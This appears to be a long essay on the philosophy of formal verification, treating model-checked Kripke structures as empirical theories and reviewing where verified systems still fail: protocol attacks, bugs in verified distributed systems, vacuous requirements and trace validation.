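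Fetzer's distinction between logical structures and causes remains. Barwise restates it as a distinction between a program as a text, which can have many copies, and a particular copy inside a computer. Proofs are about the text, while the copy causes the computer's behavior. He sees no special difficulty in this, because people understand well how the copy controls the computer. He even considers mathematical models of computers better than most other models in applied mathematics. So he accepts that proofs can't guarantee what a machine will do, but rejects the claim that people have little to gain from them.

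### Inside the computer and outside it

Barwise is much less confident about a computer's surroundings. A model of the whole system has to include the people who use it and their beliefs, wishes and abilities. He finds a computer or even the solar system easy to model by comparison. He says many supposed program errors are really situations or uses that nobody anticipated.

McCarthy deals with this by splitting the specification in two. He borrows a distinction from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle, who separated what people do in saying something from the effect of saying it. To command someone to leave is an illocutionary act, and to get the person to leave is a perlocutionary one. McCarthy imagines a program that directs aircraft at an airport:

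- An illocutionary specification relates the program's inputs, outputs and data. For example, the program clears an aircraft to land only after it has received a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program satisfies this is a purely mathematical question.
- The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely. This also depends on the sensors, the radio, the obedience of the pilots, and the absence of aircraft that don't use the system.

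With a theory of pilots, radios and aircraft, it may be possible to prove that a program which satisfies the illocutionary specification also satisfies the perlocutionary one. The conclusion is as reliable as the theory. The warning station at Thule might have perfectly satisfied an illocutionary specification by raising the alarm whenever it received a certain pattern of echoes.

McCarthy also remarks that we would be much better off if programs usually failed because of machine errors. Fetzer's argument is strongest for faults in the electronics, so this remark suggests that it concerns the less troublesome part of the gap between a proof and a physical machine. Only records of actual failures can show whether that is true.

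### Trust in the checker

With a model checker, no one has to write or read a proof. When a programmer changes a line, she can run the checker again, so it matters less that the old proof doesn't apply to the new program. But users have to trust the checker, which may contain mistakes, as Clarke and Emerson's first one did.

One could verify the checker with a second program, but then someone would have to verify that program, and so on. McCarthy answers that many people use the same verifier, so it may be worth a great deal of human work to verify it, and that a verifier can also check proofs about itself. He admits that this self-check isn't conclusive, but thinks a fault is unlikely to take exactly the form that makes a verifier wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness. That may be true of subtle faults, but a verifier that accepted every proof would accept that one too. A check by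 an independently written verifier is therefore better evidence.

Certificates reduce the amount of software that users have to trust. If the checker reports a violation, the counterexample is itself a certificate, because anyone can follow it through the model. If it reports that the property holds, it can also output an inductive invariant or, for a liveness property, a numbering of the states, which a second, much simpler program can check. To confirm mutual exclusion in the printer model, for example, the second program only has to go through eight states and fourteen transitions.

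When a SAT solver reports that a formula has no solution, it can record how it reached a contradiction. From "a or b" and "not a, or c", for example, it may infer "b or c". The record may have millions of steps, but a short program can check them one by one. If this program is correct, an error in the larger, more complicated solver may cause a record to be rejected, but it can't cause a false result to be accepted.

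This partly answers De Millo and colleagues, who thought that the social process was impossible for verification. Nobody reads the millions of steps, but people can read the short program, discuss it, rewrite it and use it for many different systems. They can do the same with the theorem that an inductive invariant is enough to prove a safety property. The social process can therefore examine the method, though not each individual proof.

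A certificate still applies only to the model. If a tool incorrectly translates a program into a Kripke structure, the checker may produce a valid certificate for the wrong structure.

### What follows if the model fits

The preservation theorem lets an engineer transfer a result from an abstract model to a concrete one, but both models are mathematical structures. She can add more detailed models below them. As McCarthy points out, people can also prove that a compiler translates correctly and that a hardware design carries out its instructions as described. Each proof replaces an assumption with a theorem relating two formal descriptions. The lowest description still has to fit the physical machine, and no theorem establishes that it does.

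A passed check of a universal property f therefore shows that every run of the machine satisfies f if each run corresponds to a path of M and the labels along that path are true of the machine. For the printer, these conditions depend on facts that nobody can deduce from the eight-state graph, including that memory cells keep their contents, that a process can't start printing after another process finds the printer free but before that other process claims it, and that no third program sends pages to the printer.

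For a property such as "a restart is possible", the path the checker found in M must instead correspond to a run the machine can perform.

The conditional is useful even though its "if" part is uncertain. If an engineer is 99% confident that the model fits in this way, and the check is correct, she should be at least 99% confident that the property holds. If both processes then print at once, she can infer that the model doesn't fit and go through the assumptions to find the false one.

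Ladkin suggests writing such conditions into the specification. If P is what the system should do, the new specification is "either the hardware has failed or P". A proof can establish this for the programmed part of a system, and if P fails in use, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. He proposes similar conditions for human operators, so that the system must meet its requirements only if the operators follow their own specification.

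If an engineer added the exception "or something happens outside that the model leaves out", the specification would cover the moon over Greenland, but it would exclude almost nothing, much like the logical truth in Ladkin's counterexample to Fetzer. To rely on the property itself, she needs evidence that the exceptions don't occur. That evidence can only come from observing the system and its surroundings, which is why some philosophers treat the model as an empirical hypothesis.

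## Model checking as a source of empirical theories

In 2011 the philosophers Nicola Angius and Guglielmo Tamburrini argued that model checking gives engineers empirical theories of computing systems. On their account, an engineer who gets a "yes" from the model checker has derived a prediction about the system, which its actual runs may prove wrong. In *Discovering Empirical Theories of Modular Software Systems*, Angius and Stefaneas (2016) extended the account to programs built from several modules and contrasted it with Hoare's axiomatic approach.

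### Theories as families of models

The positivists, who dominated the philosophy of science for much of the twentieth century, took a theory to be a set of sentences, made up of axioms and everything that follows from them. The semantic view arose as an alternative (Thomson-Jones 2012, *Models and the Semantic View*). On this view, a theory is a family of models, and sentences are one way of describing them. Two textbooks can therefore present the same theory from different axioms, as long as they describe the same models.

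Patrick Suppes argued in 1960 that "model" means the same thing in every science, namely a set of objects with relations and functions defined on them. In his example, a model of classical mechanics consists of particles, an interval of time, and functions that give each particle's position, its mass and the forces on it. Frederick Suppe added that such a model describes how things would behave if only the chosen quantities mattered. Bas van Fraassen calls a theory empirically adequate if everything observable fits into one of its models, whether or not the rest of the model is true.

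A Kripke structure has a set of states, a relation between them and a labelling function, so Angius concludes that it is a model in Suppes's sense. A path through it is analogous to a planet's trajectory. The theory of a system is a family of these structures, because a model detailed enough for one requirement may be too coarse for another. Simulation relations connect the structures by letting universal properties carry over from the coarse models to the detailed ones.

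### From the model to logged runs

Paths in a Kripke structure are infinite, but people can observe only finite runs. Suppes pointed out in 1962 that scientists in general don't compare a theory directly with what they observe, and he described a hierarchy of models in between. Angius and Tamburrini apply this hierarchy to computing. Below the theoretical model, they place a model of the experiment, which contains the finite runs that someone plans to observe, and below that a model of data, which is a structured record of the runs that person did observe.

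A microwave oven can show how this works. Angius and Tamburrini (2017), in *Explaining Engineered Computing Systems' Behaviour*, use a textbook model of an oven's controller, which has the following states:

| State | Start signal | Door | Heating | Error | Next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open (initial) | off | open | no | no | error-open, ready |
| error-open | on | open | no | yes | error-closed |
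| error-closed | on | closed | no | yes | error-open, ready |
| ready | off | closed | no | no | open, started |
| started | on | closed | no | no | warming |
| warming | on | closed | yes | no | cooking |
| cooking | off | closed | yes | no | cooking, ready, open |

The requirement AG(start → AF heat) means that whenever the start signal is on, the oven eventually heats. It fails because a user can keep repeating the same cycle forever, pressing start with the door open, closing the door, resetting the oven and opening the door again. (Angius and Tamburrini also mention a user who endlessly opens and closes the door, but the start signal is off in both states, so that path doesn't violate the requirement.) They therefore add a fairness constraint, which requires the start signal to be on, with the door closed and no error, infinitely often. Every fair path then keeps returning to "started"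 or "warming", and the requirement holds.

To test this prediction, an engineer has to settle several things that the Kripke structure leaves open. She has to decide how to measure whether the oven is heating, perhaps by the current through the magnetron, the part that produces the microwaves. She also needs a time limit. Since AF heat sets no deadline, no finite record can refute it. Suppose she allows five seconds between "started" and "warming", and then logs four runs:

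| Run | Recorded states | Does a path of the model match? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, ready, started, warming, cooking, ready | yes |
| 2 | open, error-open, error-closed, ready | yes |
| 3 | open, ready, started, ready | no |
| 4 | open, ready, started (for 30 seconds) | no |

In run 2 the oven didn't heat, but this doesn't count against the prediction, because the run could have continued with a proper start. In run 3 the user pressed a stop button that the modeller had forgotten to include. In run 4 the magnetron had burned out. Runs 3 and 4 are evidence that the model is false of this oven, though neither refutes the formula. Finite records can test a liveness property only indirectly, by testing the model that implies it.

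### Revising the model

The obvious response to run 3 is to add a transition from "started" back to "ready". A new check then fails, so a single observation has reversed the verdict. The oven never heats on the loop from "ready" to "started" and back, and the fairness constraint doesn't exclude this loop because it passes through "started" each time. The engineer may decide that the stop button is fine and weaken the requirement, so that after a start the oven must eventually heat unless the user stops it.

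Angius and Stefaneas call this process abduction, which is reasoning from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. They argue that nobody can build such a theory purely from the top down, because a proof about the model can't show whether the running machine matches it. They also rule out working purely from the bottom up, because a transition system is supposed to contain every run a program could make, some of them endless, while test records contain only short pieces of a few runs. In 2002, Alex Groce, Doron Peled and Mihalis Yannakakis published an algorithm that helps with forming the hypothesis. It feeds false counterexamples to a learning program, which updates the model, but the updated model is still a hypothesis that needs testing.

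Unlike this kind of revision, counterexample-guided refinement has a concrete model to work with and can prove that a counterexample is spurious. A tester who tries to reproduce a predicted failure on the machine can only report that it hasn't happened yet. Angius and Stefaneas acknowledge that this leaves open when to stop testing. They assign the prediction a probability, estimated from past failures, and hold that it gains support each time an attempt to refute it fails.

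Engineers usually check and test the modules of a large program separately, often with models in different notations. For example, a library system might have one module for books and one for users. A theory of each module alone wouldn't cover a user borrowing a book, which requires both modules to take a step together. Angius and Stefaneas, who give this example, therefore propose a separate hierarchy for each pair of modules that interact. They use the theory of institutions, a branch of abstract mathematics, to translate between the notations without changing which formulas are true.

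### Laws with conditions attached

Angius describes a universal formula that has passed a check as law-like, meaning that it has the form of a law of nature but still needs testing. The comparison makes sense because such a formula covers more than the runs that happen to occur. If the oven's requirement is law-like, it implies that the oven would have heated yesterday if someone had started it properly. By contrast, "All the coins in this pocket are silver" may be true by accident, and it doesn't imply that a copper coin put there would turn to silver.

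Frederick Brooks held that computer scientists produce phenomena instead of discovering laws about them, as Angius, Primiero and Turner (2025) report in *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, their revision of a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The oven's law does apply to only one controller, and it may lapse when the manufacturer updates the software. But generalisations in biology can also be local, and some lapse when a species evolves.

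Laws outside basic physics usually hold only ceteris paribus, "other things being equal". For example, a rise in price reduces demand unless people expect a further rise. Angius treats fairness constraints as ceteris paribus clauses. In his traffic light example, the constraint excludes runs in which damage to a circuit keeps the light on one colour for ever. He takes such constraints to express the assumption that the hardware works properly.

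That seems too narrow, because the constraint on the oven is mainly about its user, and the constraints in the alternating bit protocol were about the channel. Fairness constraints are also somewhat more precise than the "other things being equal" clauses of other sciences. Philosophers worry that such a clause may mean no more than "except when it isn't so", which would make the law empty. A fairness constraint lists exactly the states that a run has to keep visiting, so it can't be used to explain away every failure.

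However, fairness constraints contain only some of the conditions, because they can exclude a path only if the model contains it. If a stray particle flips a bit and the oven starts heating with the door open, no path of the model matches, because no state in the table combines heating with an open door. When the modeller left that state out, she assumed that this wouldn't happen, but the list of fairness constraints doesn't include that assumption.

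### Leaving out and distorting

Philosophers distinguish two ways in which scientists simplify. In Aristotelian abstraction, scientists leave out whatever is irrelevant to their question, as when an astronomer treats planets as having only a shape and a mass. In Galilean idealization, they assume something they know to be false, such as a plane without friction, to make the problem easier. Angius classifies data abstraction, which merges states that differ only in irrelevant data, as Aristotelian.

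In practice, though, merging states often does both. The oven model leaves out the timer, so all the moments of cooking become one state with a transition to itself. The oven in the model can therefore cook forever, which the real one can't. Angius and Tamburrini call this a permissive idealization, because it adds runs that the system can't perform. A fairness constraint is what they call a restrictive idealization, which removes runs that are physically possible.

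A permissive idealization only adds runs, so it doesn't undermine a "yes" for a universal requirement. Angius and Tamburrini therefore see no need to remove a spurious path unless it causes a false alarm. Endless cooking doesn't affect whether the oven starts heating, but it would cause a false alarm if the requirement were that the oven eventually stops. A restrictive idealization, by contrast, makes a "yes" depend on the assumption that the excluded runs don't occur.

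Angius also compares refinement with a practice in biology, where researchers use several models of the same thing because no single model can be simple, general and precise at once. Refinement likewise trades simplicity against information. But each refined model is an abstraction of the same program, so the models can't contradict one another about which universal properties the program has. Biologists don't have this guarantee, and Angius and Tamburrini warn that researchers who model cells with these methods, and idealize heavily, may end up with several incompatible models.

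### Explaining a wrong result

A theory should also help explain what people observe, including errors. Angius and Tamburrini start from the fact that engineers describe a computer at many levels, from what users want down through a definition, a program, the machine instructions, the logic circuits and the transistors. Each level specifies how to do what the level above requires and sets requirements for the level below.

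Their example is a program for the factorial function, where 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. It sets i to 0 and f to 1. While i < n, it adds 1 to i and multiplies f by i. Suppose the computer returns something other than 6 for the input 3. The cause could be at any of these levels:

- The definition may say 0! = 2 instead of 0! = 1. A program that follows this definition doubles every result and returns 12.
- The program may have i ≤ n in place of i < n. It then goes through the loop once too often and returns 24. For the input 0 it still returns the right answer, 1.
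- A transistor may fail to switch, so that a memory cell holds the wrong bit.

To explain the error, Angius and Tamburrini look for the highest level that fails to do what the level above requires. If the program contains i ≤ n, a description of the transistors would help to explain why the computer returned 24, but not why 24 is wrong, because the transistors executed the program correctly. The explanation has to go down to the transistors only when the hardware is faulty. Even then, engineers can usually treat a transistor as switching instantly from 0 to 1, although its voltage changes continuously.

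A model checker's counterexample can serve as an explanation at one of the higher levels. If a customer complains that an oven stayed cold, the path through "error-open" may show why, but only if the oven went through those states. Angius and Tamburrini suggest checking this by starting the real system in the same conditions and comparing its run with the path. Testing alone can't separate a fault in the program from a fault in the machine. But if a program has passed its check and the system still fails, engineers have reason to suspect the hardware or the model, as Angius and Stefaneas point out.

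### Three paradigms of computer science

Angius uses these comparisons to argue that the study of computing systems is a science. Eden (2007), in *Three Paradigms of Computer Science*, distinguishes three views of the discipline:

| Paradigm | What computer science is | How people learn about programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | a branch of mathematics | by deduction, which gives certainty |
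| Engineering ("technocratic") | an engineering discipline | by testing, which gives probable estimates of reliability |
| Scientific | an empirical science | by deduction and experiment together |

Eden takes the distinction from Peter Wegner, who held in 1976 that the scientific view dominated the 1950s, the mathematical view the 1960s, and the engineering view the 1970s. Angius places model checking in the scientific paradigm because engineers deduce properties from a model and then test them on the running system.

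But this combination doesn't distinguish science from engineering. Bridge builders also calculate loads from a model and then test the bridge. *Computing and Experiments* objects that the case for computing as a science often reduces scientific method to a short list of steps, from forming a hypothesis to analysing the results. The Stanford entry itself reports that much software testing is exploratory. Testers often have no theory to guide them, and they act as users, whereas the experimenter in a theory-driven experiment stays outside. The entry takes five kinds of computing experiment from Matti Tedre, and only the controlled experiment resembles those in theory-driven sciences.

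An engineer who logs an oven's runs to see whether they fit a model is probably doing something close to a controlled experiment, unlike one who presses buttons at random to see what breaks. Either way, whether the model fits the oven is an empirical question, however universities classify the subject.

### Does any structure count as a scientific model?

Suppes's definition is very easy to satisfy. The graph of all positions in noughts and crosses has objects, a relation and labels, and so does a graph that someone draws at random. So the fact that a Kripke structure fits the definition is little evidence that it belongs to empirical science.

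James Moor and Paul Thagard held that computer programs aren't theories. According to the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*, their reason was that programs are neither sets of declarative sentences nor set-theoretic models. This objection doesn't apply to Angius and Tamburrini's view, because they count the Kripke structures as the theory and the program as part of what the theory is about. But their view leaves open what connects a particular structure with a particular system.

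The structure has to match the recorded runs, but such a match can be trivial. Suppose someone measures the temperature of a brick wall six times and gets six different values. If she can decide afterwards what each value stands for, she can let the first mean "open", the second "ready" and so on, and by that standard the wall has performed run 1 of the oven. The Stanford entry discusses this difficulty for theories of what it means for a physical system to compute. One proposed remedy requires the match to cover what would have happened in other circumstances too, and another requires it to survive small disturbances. The oven meets both conditions, since opening the door would have changed its state and a slightly warmer kitchen would not have.

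The model of the experiment specifies, before the test, which measurement counts as "door closed" and which as "heating". Without it, the claim that a Kripke structure represents a system would have almost no content.

A structure can also fit every possible record and still be of little use. Four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations. A model with all 16 as states and a transition from each state to every state, including itself, has 256 transitions and matches any record of those facts, including runs 3 and 4. But it satisfies hardly any useful requirement, since the start signal can stay on forever without any heat. Removing transitions can only add to the universal properties that hold, as long as every state keeps a successor. A model that passes demanding checks must therefore exclude many runs, and observing any of them could refute it. This is a better reason than Suppes's definition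 for treating a checked model as a scientific hypothesis.

### Repairing the oven or revising the theory

When an observation contradicts a theory, scientists revise the theory. In run 4, with the broken magnetron, everybody would repair the oven instead. For this reason, Raymond Turner thinks a specification is quite different from a theory. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes his argument from 2011. If his computer doesn't meet its specification, he expects the manufacturer to supply one that does, and would be surprised to receive a revised specification. For Turner, something becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". It is then a norm, so a system that violates it is at fault.

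The 2025 revision extends this to models. A model and a specification may contain the same information but differ in their "direction of governance": people correct a model that doesn't match the system, but they correct the system when it doesn't match the specification.

The vocabulary obscures this distinction. Computer scientists often call the Kripke structure a "system specification" and the formula a "property specification", although in Turner's sense only the formula is usually a specification. Partridge and Galton (1995), in *The Specification of 'Specification'*, found that the word has no single agreed meaning. The mix-up may explain why two remarks about failed tests in the 2025 entry seem to conflict. One treats the Kripke structure as a hypothesis to be tested. The other says that people respond to a failed test by revising the system, not the hypothesis. The remarks are compatible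 because the first is about the structure and the second is about the formula.

In *Computational Intention*, Turner also agrees that some of what engineers believe about specifications is empirical, and says that only experiment can establish that a physical device meets its specification. The formula AG(start → AF heat) is a norm, the Kripke structure is a description, and "This oven satisfies the formula" is a hypothesis, which may be false. If it is, people reject the hypothesis and repair the oven, which gives them a new hypothesis to test.

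The separation is less clear in practice. A team that designs a protocol before writing any code uses its Kripke structure as a norm and treats the code as wrong if it behaves differently, but may later use the same structure to predict what the finished program will do. If run 3 came from such a project, we couldn't tell from the log alone whether to add the stop button to the model or remove it from the oven. Turner admits that people revise specifications too, for instance because a client changes her mind or the device turns out to be impossible or too expensive to build.

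So the right direction of correction depends on how an engineer is using a model, not on the kind of object involved, and she has to know which way she is using it. When she uses it for prediction, only the scientist's direction is legitimate. The oven in run 4 still counts as an exception to "properly started ovens heat", even if a technician repairs it the same afternoon. Unlike an astronomer, who can't move a planet to save a theory, an engineer can make her theory true by changing the oven. If she blames every mismatch on a faulty oven and then forgets about it, no observation can count against her model. She can avoid this by recording each repair as a failed prediction.

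### What this adds to Barwise's conditional

Barwise had already said that a theorem about a model corresponds to a fact about the world if the model fits. In this respect, the third position is compatible with the second. A passed check establishes a truth about an abstraction, which yields a hypothesis about the machine when combined with the claim that the abstraction fits it.

Angius and Stefaneas go further, claiming that the mappings between the levels ensure that actual executions correspond to paths of the model, and that this meets Fetzer's objection. But the mappings can ensure this correspondence only for recorded runs. Fetzer's objection concerned what a machine will do in future, and inferring that from recorded runs is still induction. Fetzer himself had allowed for verification of this relative kind.

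The account does separate Barwise's "if" into three parts. Simulation relations between the models are established by proof. The measurements and time limits are chosen, and other people can inspect and criticise those choices. Only the comparison with the recorded runs depends on observation, and the usual statistics for random test runs apply to it, with each run counted by whether it fits the model.

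Such runs also support more than the one property an engineer set out to test. A run that fits the model satisfies every safety requirement verified on that model, so she doesn't need separate tests for each, and the same records will support requirements added later. The runs even lend some indirect support to liveness properties. But if none of the users she observed pressed the stop button, every run could fit a model that leaves the button out.

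## Where checked systems still fail

A positive result from a model checker can mislead an engineer if the requirement is wrong, the model doesn't fit the system, or the checker made an error. In his part of the Turing lecture by Clarke and colleagues, Sifakis similarly divides verification into specifying the requirements, building a faithful model, and developing algorithms that can handle large models. In 2009 he considered the algorithms fairly efficient, except on very large systems, but saw basic open problems in the other two tasks.

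He also uses faithfulness to explain why model checking succeeded with hardware first. Chip designers describe how the contents of a chip's registers change at each clock tick. A tool can translate this description into Boolean equations that define an exact finite model, so nobody has to decide what to leave out. For systems that combine software and hardware, even ones as simple as a node in a wireless sensor network, engineers still had to test physical prototypes or write one-off simulations.

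### What model checkers have found

A model also has to include the system's surroundings. Visser, Dwyer and Whalen (2012), in *The hidden models of model checking*, count this among the hardest parts of model checking. If the model of the surroundings allows every possible input, the number of states may explode. If it allows too few inputs, the checker may prove a property of the model that fails in real use. Modelling the surroundings is again easier for hardware engineers, because many chips have to work for nearly any input, and a model that allows every input is easy to write. IBM, for example, used its model checker RuleBase on the Power4 processor.

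Microsoft got around the difficulty for device drivers, the programs Windows uses to control printers, disks and other devices. Its Static Driver Verifier, which came out of the SLAM project, checks whether a driver calls the functions of the Windows kernel correctly. Every driver deals with the same kernel, so Microsoft could write one model of the kernel's functions and ship it with the tool, and driver developers don't have to write any model themselves. Visser and colleagues report that the tool had become a regular part of driver development, and they think industrial successes with software have mostly come from areas narrow enough for this approach.

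For a security protocol, the surroundings include an attacker. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people, say Alice and Bob, make sure that they are talking to each other. Each has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Leaving aside how they obtain the keys, the protocol has three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new secret number, encrypted for Bob.
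2. Bob sends back her number and a new secret number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

In 1996 Gavin Lowe used a model checker called FDR to show that someone else can return Bob's number and be mistaken for Alice, even though only Alice can read the second message. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user. Mallory decrypts her first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it to him. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read this reply, but he forwards it to Alice. She thinks it is Mallory's own answer, so she sends Bob's number back encrypted for Mallory. Mallory decrypts the number and sends it to Bob, who now believes that he is talking to Alice.

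Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to the second message. Alice, who expects an answer from Mallory, then sees the wrong name and stops. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol in a small system, and Lowe proved separately that the result carries over to systems of any size. Finding the original attack depended on how he modeled the attacker. If he had assumed that every legitimate user is honest, the model would not have contained that attack.

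In 2008, Alessandro Armando and colleagues found a similar flaw in the single sign-on that Google offered to business customers. With single sign-on, a user logs in once and receives a signed statement of identity to show to other services. Google departed from the SAML standard because its statement did not name the service it was meant for. A dishonest service could therefore show the statement to a Google service and pose as the user. The researchers found the attack in a model and then carried it out on a real installation.

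Amazon engineers have checked designs for cloud services in TLA+. Leslie Lamport's language combines a description of a system's states and steps with a temporal logic, and the model checker TLC visits every reachable state of such a description. *TLA-Prover* (Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues, 2026) dates Amazon's use of TLA+ to 2011 and mentions the database DynamoDB and the storage services S3 and Elastic Block Store. Amazon's engineers, led by Chris Newcombe, described the experience in 2015.

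In nearly all these successes, model checking found an error, which an engineer can confirm by reproducing it on the real system. We can't learn from them how often a "yes" result, meaning that the property holds, turns out to be wrong.

### Bugs in systems with correctness proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three research prototypes that had passed verification, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each stores copies of the same data on several servers. IronFleet and Verdi use the protocols MultiPaxos and Raft, which are supposed to make the servers behave like a single one even if some of them crash. Chapar offers a weaker guarantee, that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

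The developers had verified these servers by machine-checked proof, not by model checking. Such a proof covers the program's own code, so the fit should if anything be better than with a model that someone has written by hand. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading the code, disturbing the network and simulating crashes. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs |
|---|---|
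| Shim layer (connects the verified code to the network, disk and libraries) | 11 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Distributed protocols | 0 |

Most of the bugs in the shim layer came from wrong assumptions about what lies beneath it. Verdi's developers assumed that a server receives each client request in one piece. When the network delivered only part of a request at first, the server crashed. Chapar's developers assumed that no message arrives twice. Suppose client A stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request", and client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply". If the network then delivers A's first message again, the server puts "NA" back. Client C can now see B's reply but not the request it answers, which Chapar was supposed to prevent.

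One of the crashes occurred in code that a tool had generated from a verified function. The function builds a list of the entries a slow server has missed, calling itself once for each entry. If the server was more than 500,000 requests behind, these calls used up the memory reserved for them. The function is mathematically correct, but the proof didn't account for memory.

The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. IronFleet's developers had packaged the prover, the program that searches for proofs, with incompatible libraries, which made it crash. The build tool read the message that there were zero errors and stopped before the next message, which reported the crash. It therefore accepted every program, even one that asserted something false. A certificate would have helped, since a crashed prover doesn't produce one. None of the critical tool bugs was in the part that does the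 logical reasoning.

The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because these protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also went through a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found protocol bugs in every one. They explain the difference by redundancy. A mistake in verified code survives only if someone has also made a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier. But only 12 of the 555 reports concerned protocols, while 390 concerned storage on a single machine or management tools, so proofs about protocols leave most of the bugs in such systems untouched. (The two sets of figures don't show how much safer the verified systems are, because the unverified ones are much larger and have many more users.)

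The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence that a proof establishes a mathematical truth about a program, and that this truth is worth having. The eleven bugs in the shim layer fit the view that such a truth may not hold for the machine. They occur even on computers whose electronics work perfectly, because the software around the verified part doesn't behave as the proof assumes, so they aren't the kind of failure that Fetzer's argument fits best. The bugs are consistent with McCarthy's suspicion that machine errors are the lesser problem, but they don't confirm it, because Fonseca and colleagues didn't look for faults in hardware or operating systems.

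### Comparing a model with logged runs

When engineers check a design in TLA+, they usually write the program separately, in a language such as C++ or Java. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe a cheap way to look for differences between the two:

1. A programmer adds statements to the program that log important events as it runs.
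2. A tool collects the logs into a single file, which serves as a model of data.
3. TLC searches for a path of the TLA+ model on which the logged events occur in the same order.

If there is no such path, the program is wrong, the model is wrong, or the programmer has put a logging statement in the wrong place.

Suppose a programmer claims to have implemented the nine-state printer model, in which the first process to request the printer prints first. The program's log shows a request from process 1, then a request from process 2, then process 2 printing. In the model, the two requests lead to the state tt(1), from which only process 1 can print. No path in the model matches the log, so the claim is false. The eight-state model, which doesn't record which process made the first request, has a matching path.

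The result depends on what the programmer logs. If she had logged only process 2, the file would read "process 2 asks, process 2 prints", which fits the nine-state model. TLC can fill in steps missing from the log, so the less the log contains, the easier it is to find a matching path.

Trace validation can reveal that a model leaves out something the system does, but not that the model allows too much. Omissions are the dangerous kind of error for universal requirements. Cirstea and colleagues say that the method doesn't formally guarantee correctness, even for an extensively verified model, but that they found it very useful for discovering discrepancies. They have also used it to work out a TLA+ model of an existing program.

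In 2025 Heidi Howard and colleagues reported on the Confidential Consortium Framework, software behind one of Microsoft's cloud services. They had added trace validation to the automatic tests that run whenever someone changes the code, and they found several subtle bugs in the design and the program before they could affect customers. Repeating the comparison after every change is sensible because the changed program may no longer match the model.

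This practice fits the view that a model is an empirical hypothesis. The engineers keep looking for new observations that could show that the model does not match the program.

### Requirements that pass too easily

The formula AG(request → AF answer) means that every request eventually gets an answer. It is vacuously true in any model where nobody can make a request. For example, if a modeller of two processes sharing a printer forgets the transitions with which a process starts trying to print, both processes stay neutral forever. The model then satisfies mutual exclusion and the requirement that a waiting process eventually prints.

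A checker can detect this by replacing part of the formula with the most demanding condition possible and checking again. In AG(t1 → AF c1), it replaces "AF c1" with "false". The new formula, AG(t1 → false), is true only if process 1 is never trying. If it also passes, the original passed vacuously, because what happens after a request made no difference to the result. In the nine-state model the new formula fails, and the run from nn to tn is a counterexample. An engineer can use this run as an example of a situation where the original requirement applies.

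Fairness constraints can also make a requirement pass vacuously. If no path satisfies the modeller's constraint, there are no fair paths to check, so every formula that begins with AG is true. This includes AG(c1 ∧ c2), which means that both processes are always printing. A simple safeguard is to use the checker to test whether any fair path exists.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported in 2001 that about a fifth of requirements typically passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the requirement or the model of its surroundings. The figure covers only these early runs, not the vacuous passes that remained once the engineers had finished. But it shows that people who check hardware for a living often write requirements that don't do what they intended.

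One of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found is similar. Chapar's developers used model checking for the client programs. One of these clients uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and a second client that sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The programmer wrote a test that runs only if the post is there, but the test checks for the post again instead of the photo. The assertion could never fail, whatever the servers did, so its success was no evidence about them.

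A passed check still establishes a mathematical truth about the model. "Whenever process 1 is trying, it eventually prints" is true of a model in which process 1 never tries, but proving this gives the engineer no reason to expect her printer to work.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A specification can also be too weak even when none of its formulas passes vacuously. The two requirements given at the start of the printer example show this. If we remove the transition from tt to tc in the eight-state model, process 1 always goes first when both processes are waiting. Mutual exclusion still holds, and so does the second requirement, because process 1 now always gets to print after asking. But process 2 can wait for ever while process 1 prints again and again. The specification allows this because it contains no formula about process 2's requests.

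Engineers can look for such gaps with coverage measures, which involve changing the model slightly and checking whether any requirement then fails. In the nine-state model, for example, a tool could change the label of nn so that process 2 counts as trying there. Neither formula mentions t2, so both still hold, which shows the engineer that the specification does not cover this label. If she adds AG(t2 → AF c2), the changed model fails, because from nn process 1 can keep printing while process 2 does nothing.

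Fonseca and colleagues did something similar with IronFleet. Its servers detect repeated requests so that they don't, for example, add 1 to a counter twice when the client asked only once. The researchers switched this feature off by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. They then wrote a tool that searches for such changes by disabling pieces of code at random. For three of IronFleet's functions, it needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that passed verification.

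They count this as a bug in the specification, but IronFleet's developers disagreed. The developers knew the specification didn't require the feature, and they didn't understand the correctness condition they had set out to prove as including it. They responded by adding a comment to the code. The disagreement was about what users of such a system are entitled to expect, which no coverage measure could have settled.

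In the lecture by Clarke and colleagues, Sifakis says that requirements should be sound and complete. They are sound if at least one model satisfies them all, which software can check automatically. Completeness means that they leave out nothing important, but he saw no agreed way to define or achieve it. A specification that describes a system exactly would be complete, though he thought this probably unattainable for any nontrivial system.

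Coverage is at best a partial substitute. Changing the model can reveal something in it that the requirements ignore, but not something missing from both. For example, if none of the states in a model of a missile warning system concerned the moon, changing them would not have revealed the omission to its designers.

Sometimes people know what they want a system to do but can't express it in the logic they are using. For example, hardware that counts clock cycles may need something to hold at every even step, whatever happens at the odd steps, and LTL can't express that. Industry solved this problem with a richer language called PSL. In 2009 Sifakis still saw no rigorous way to state many other requirements, such as privacy or a limit on how much a signal's timing may vary.

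### Language models as authors

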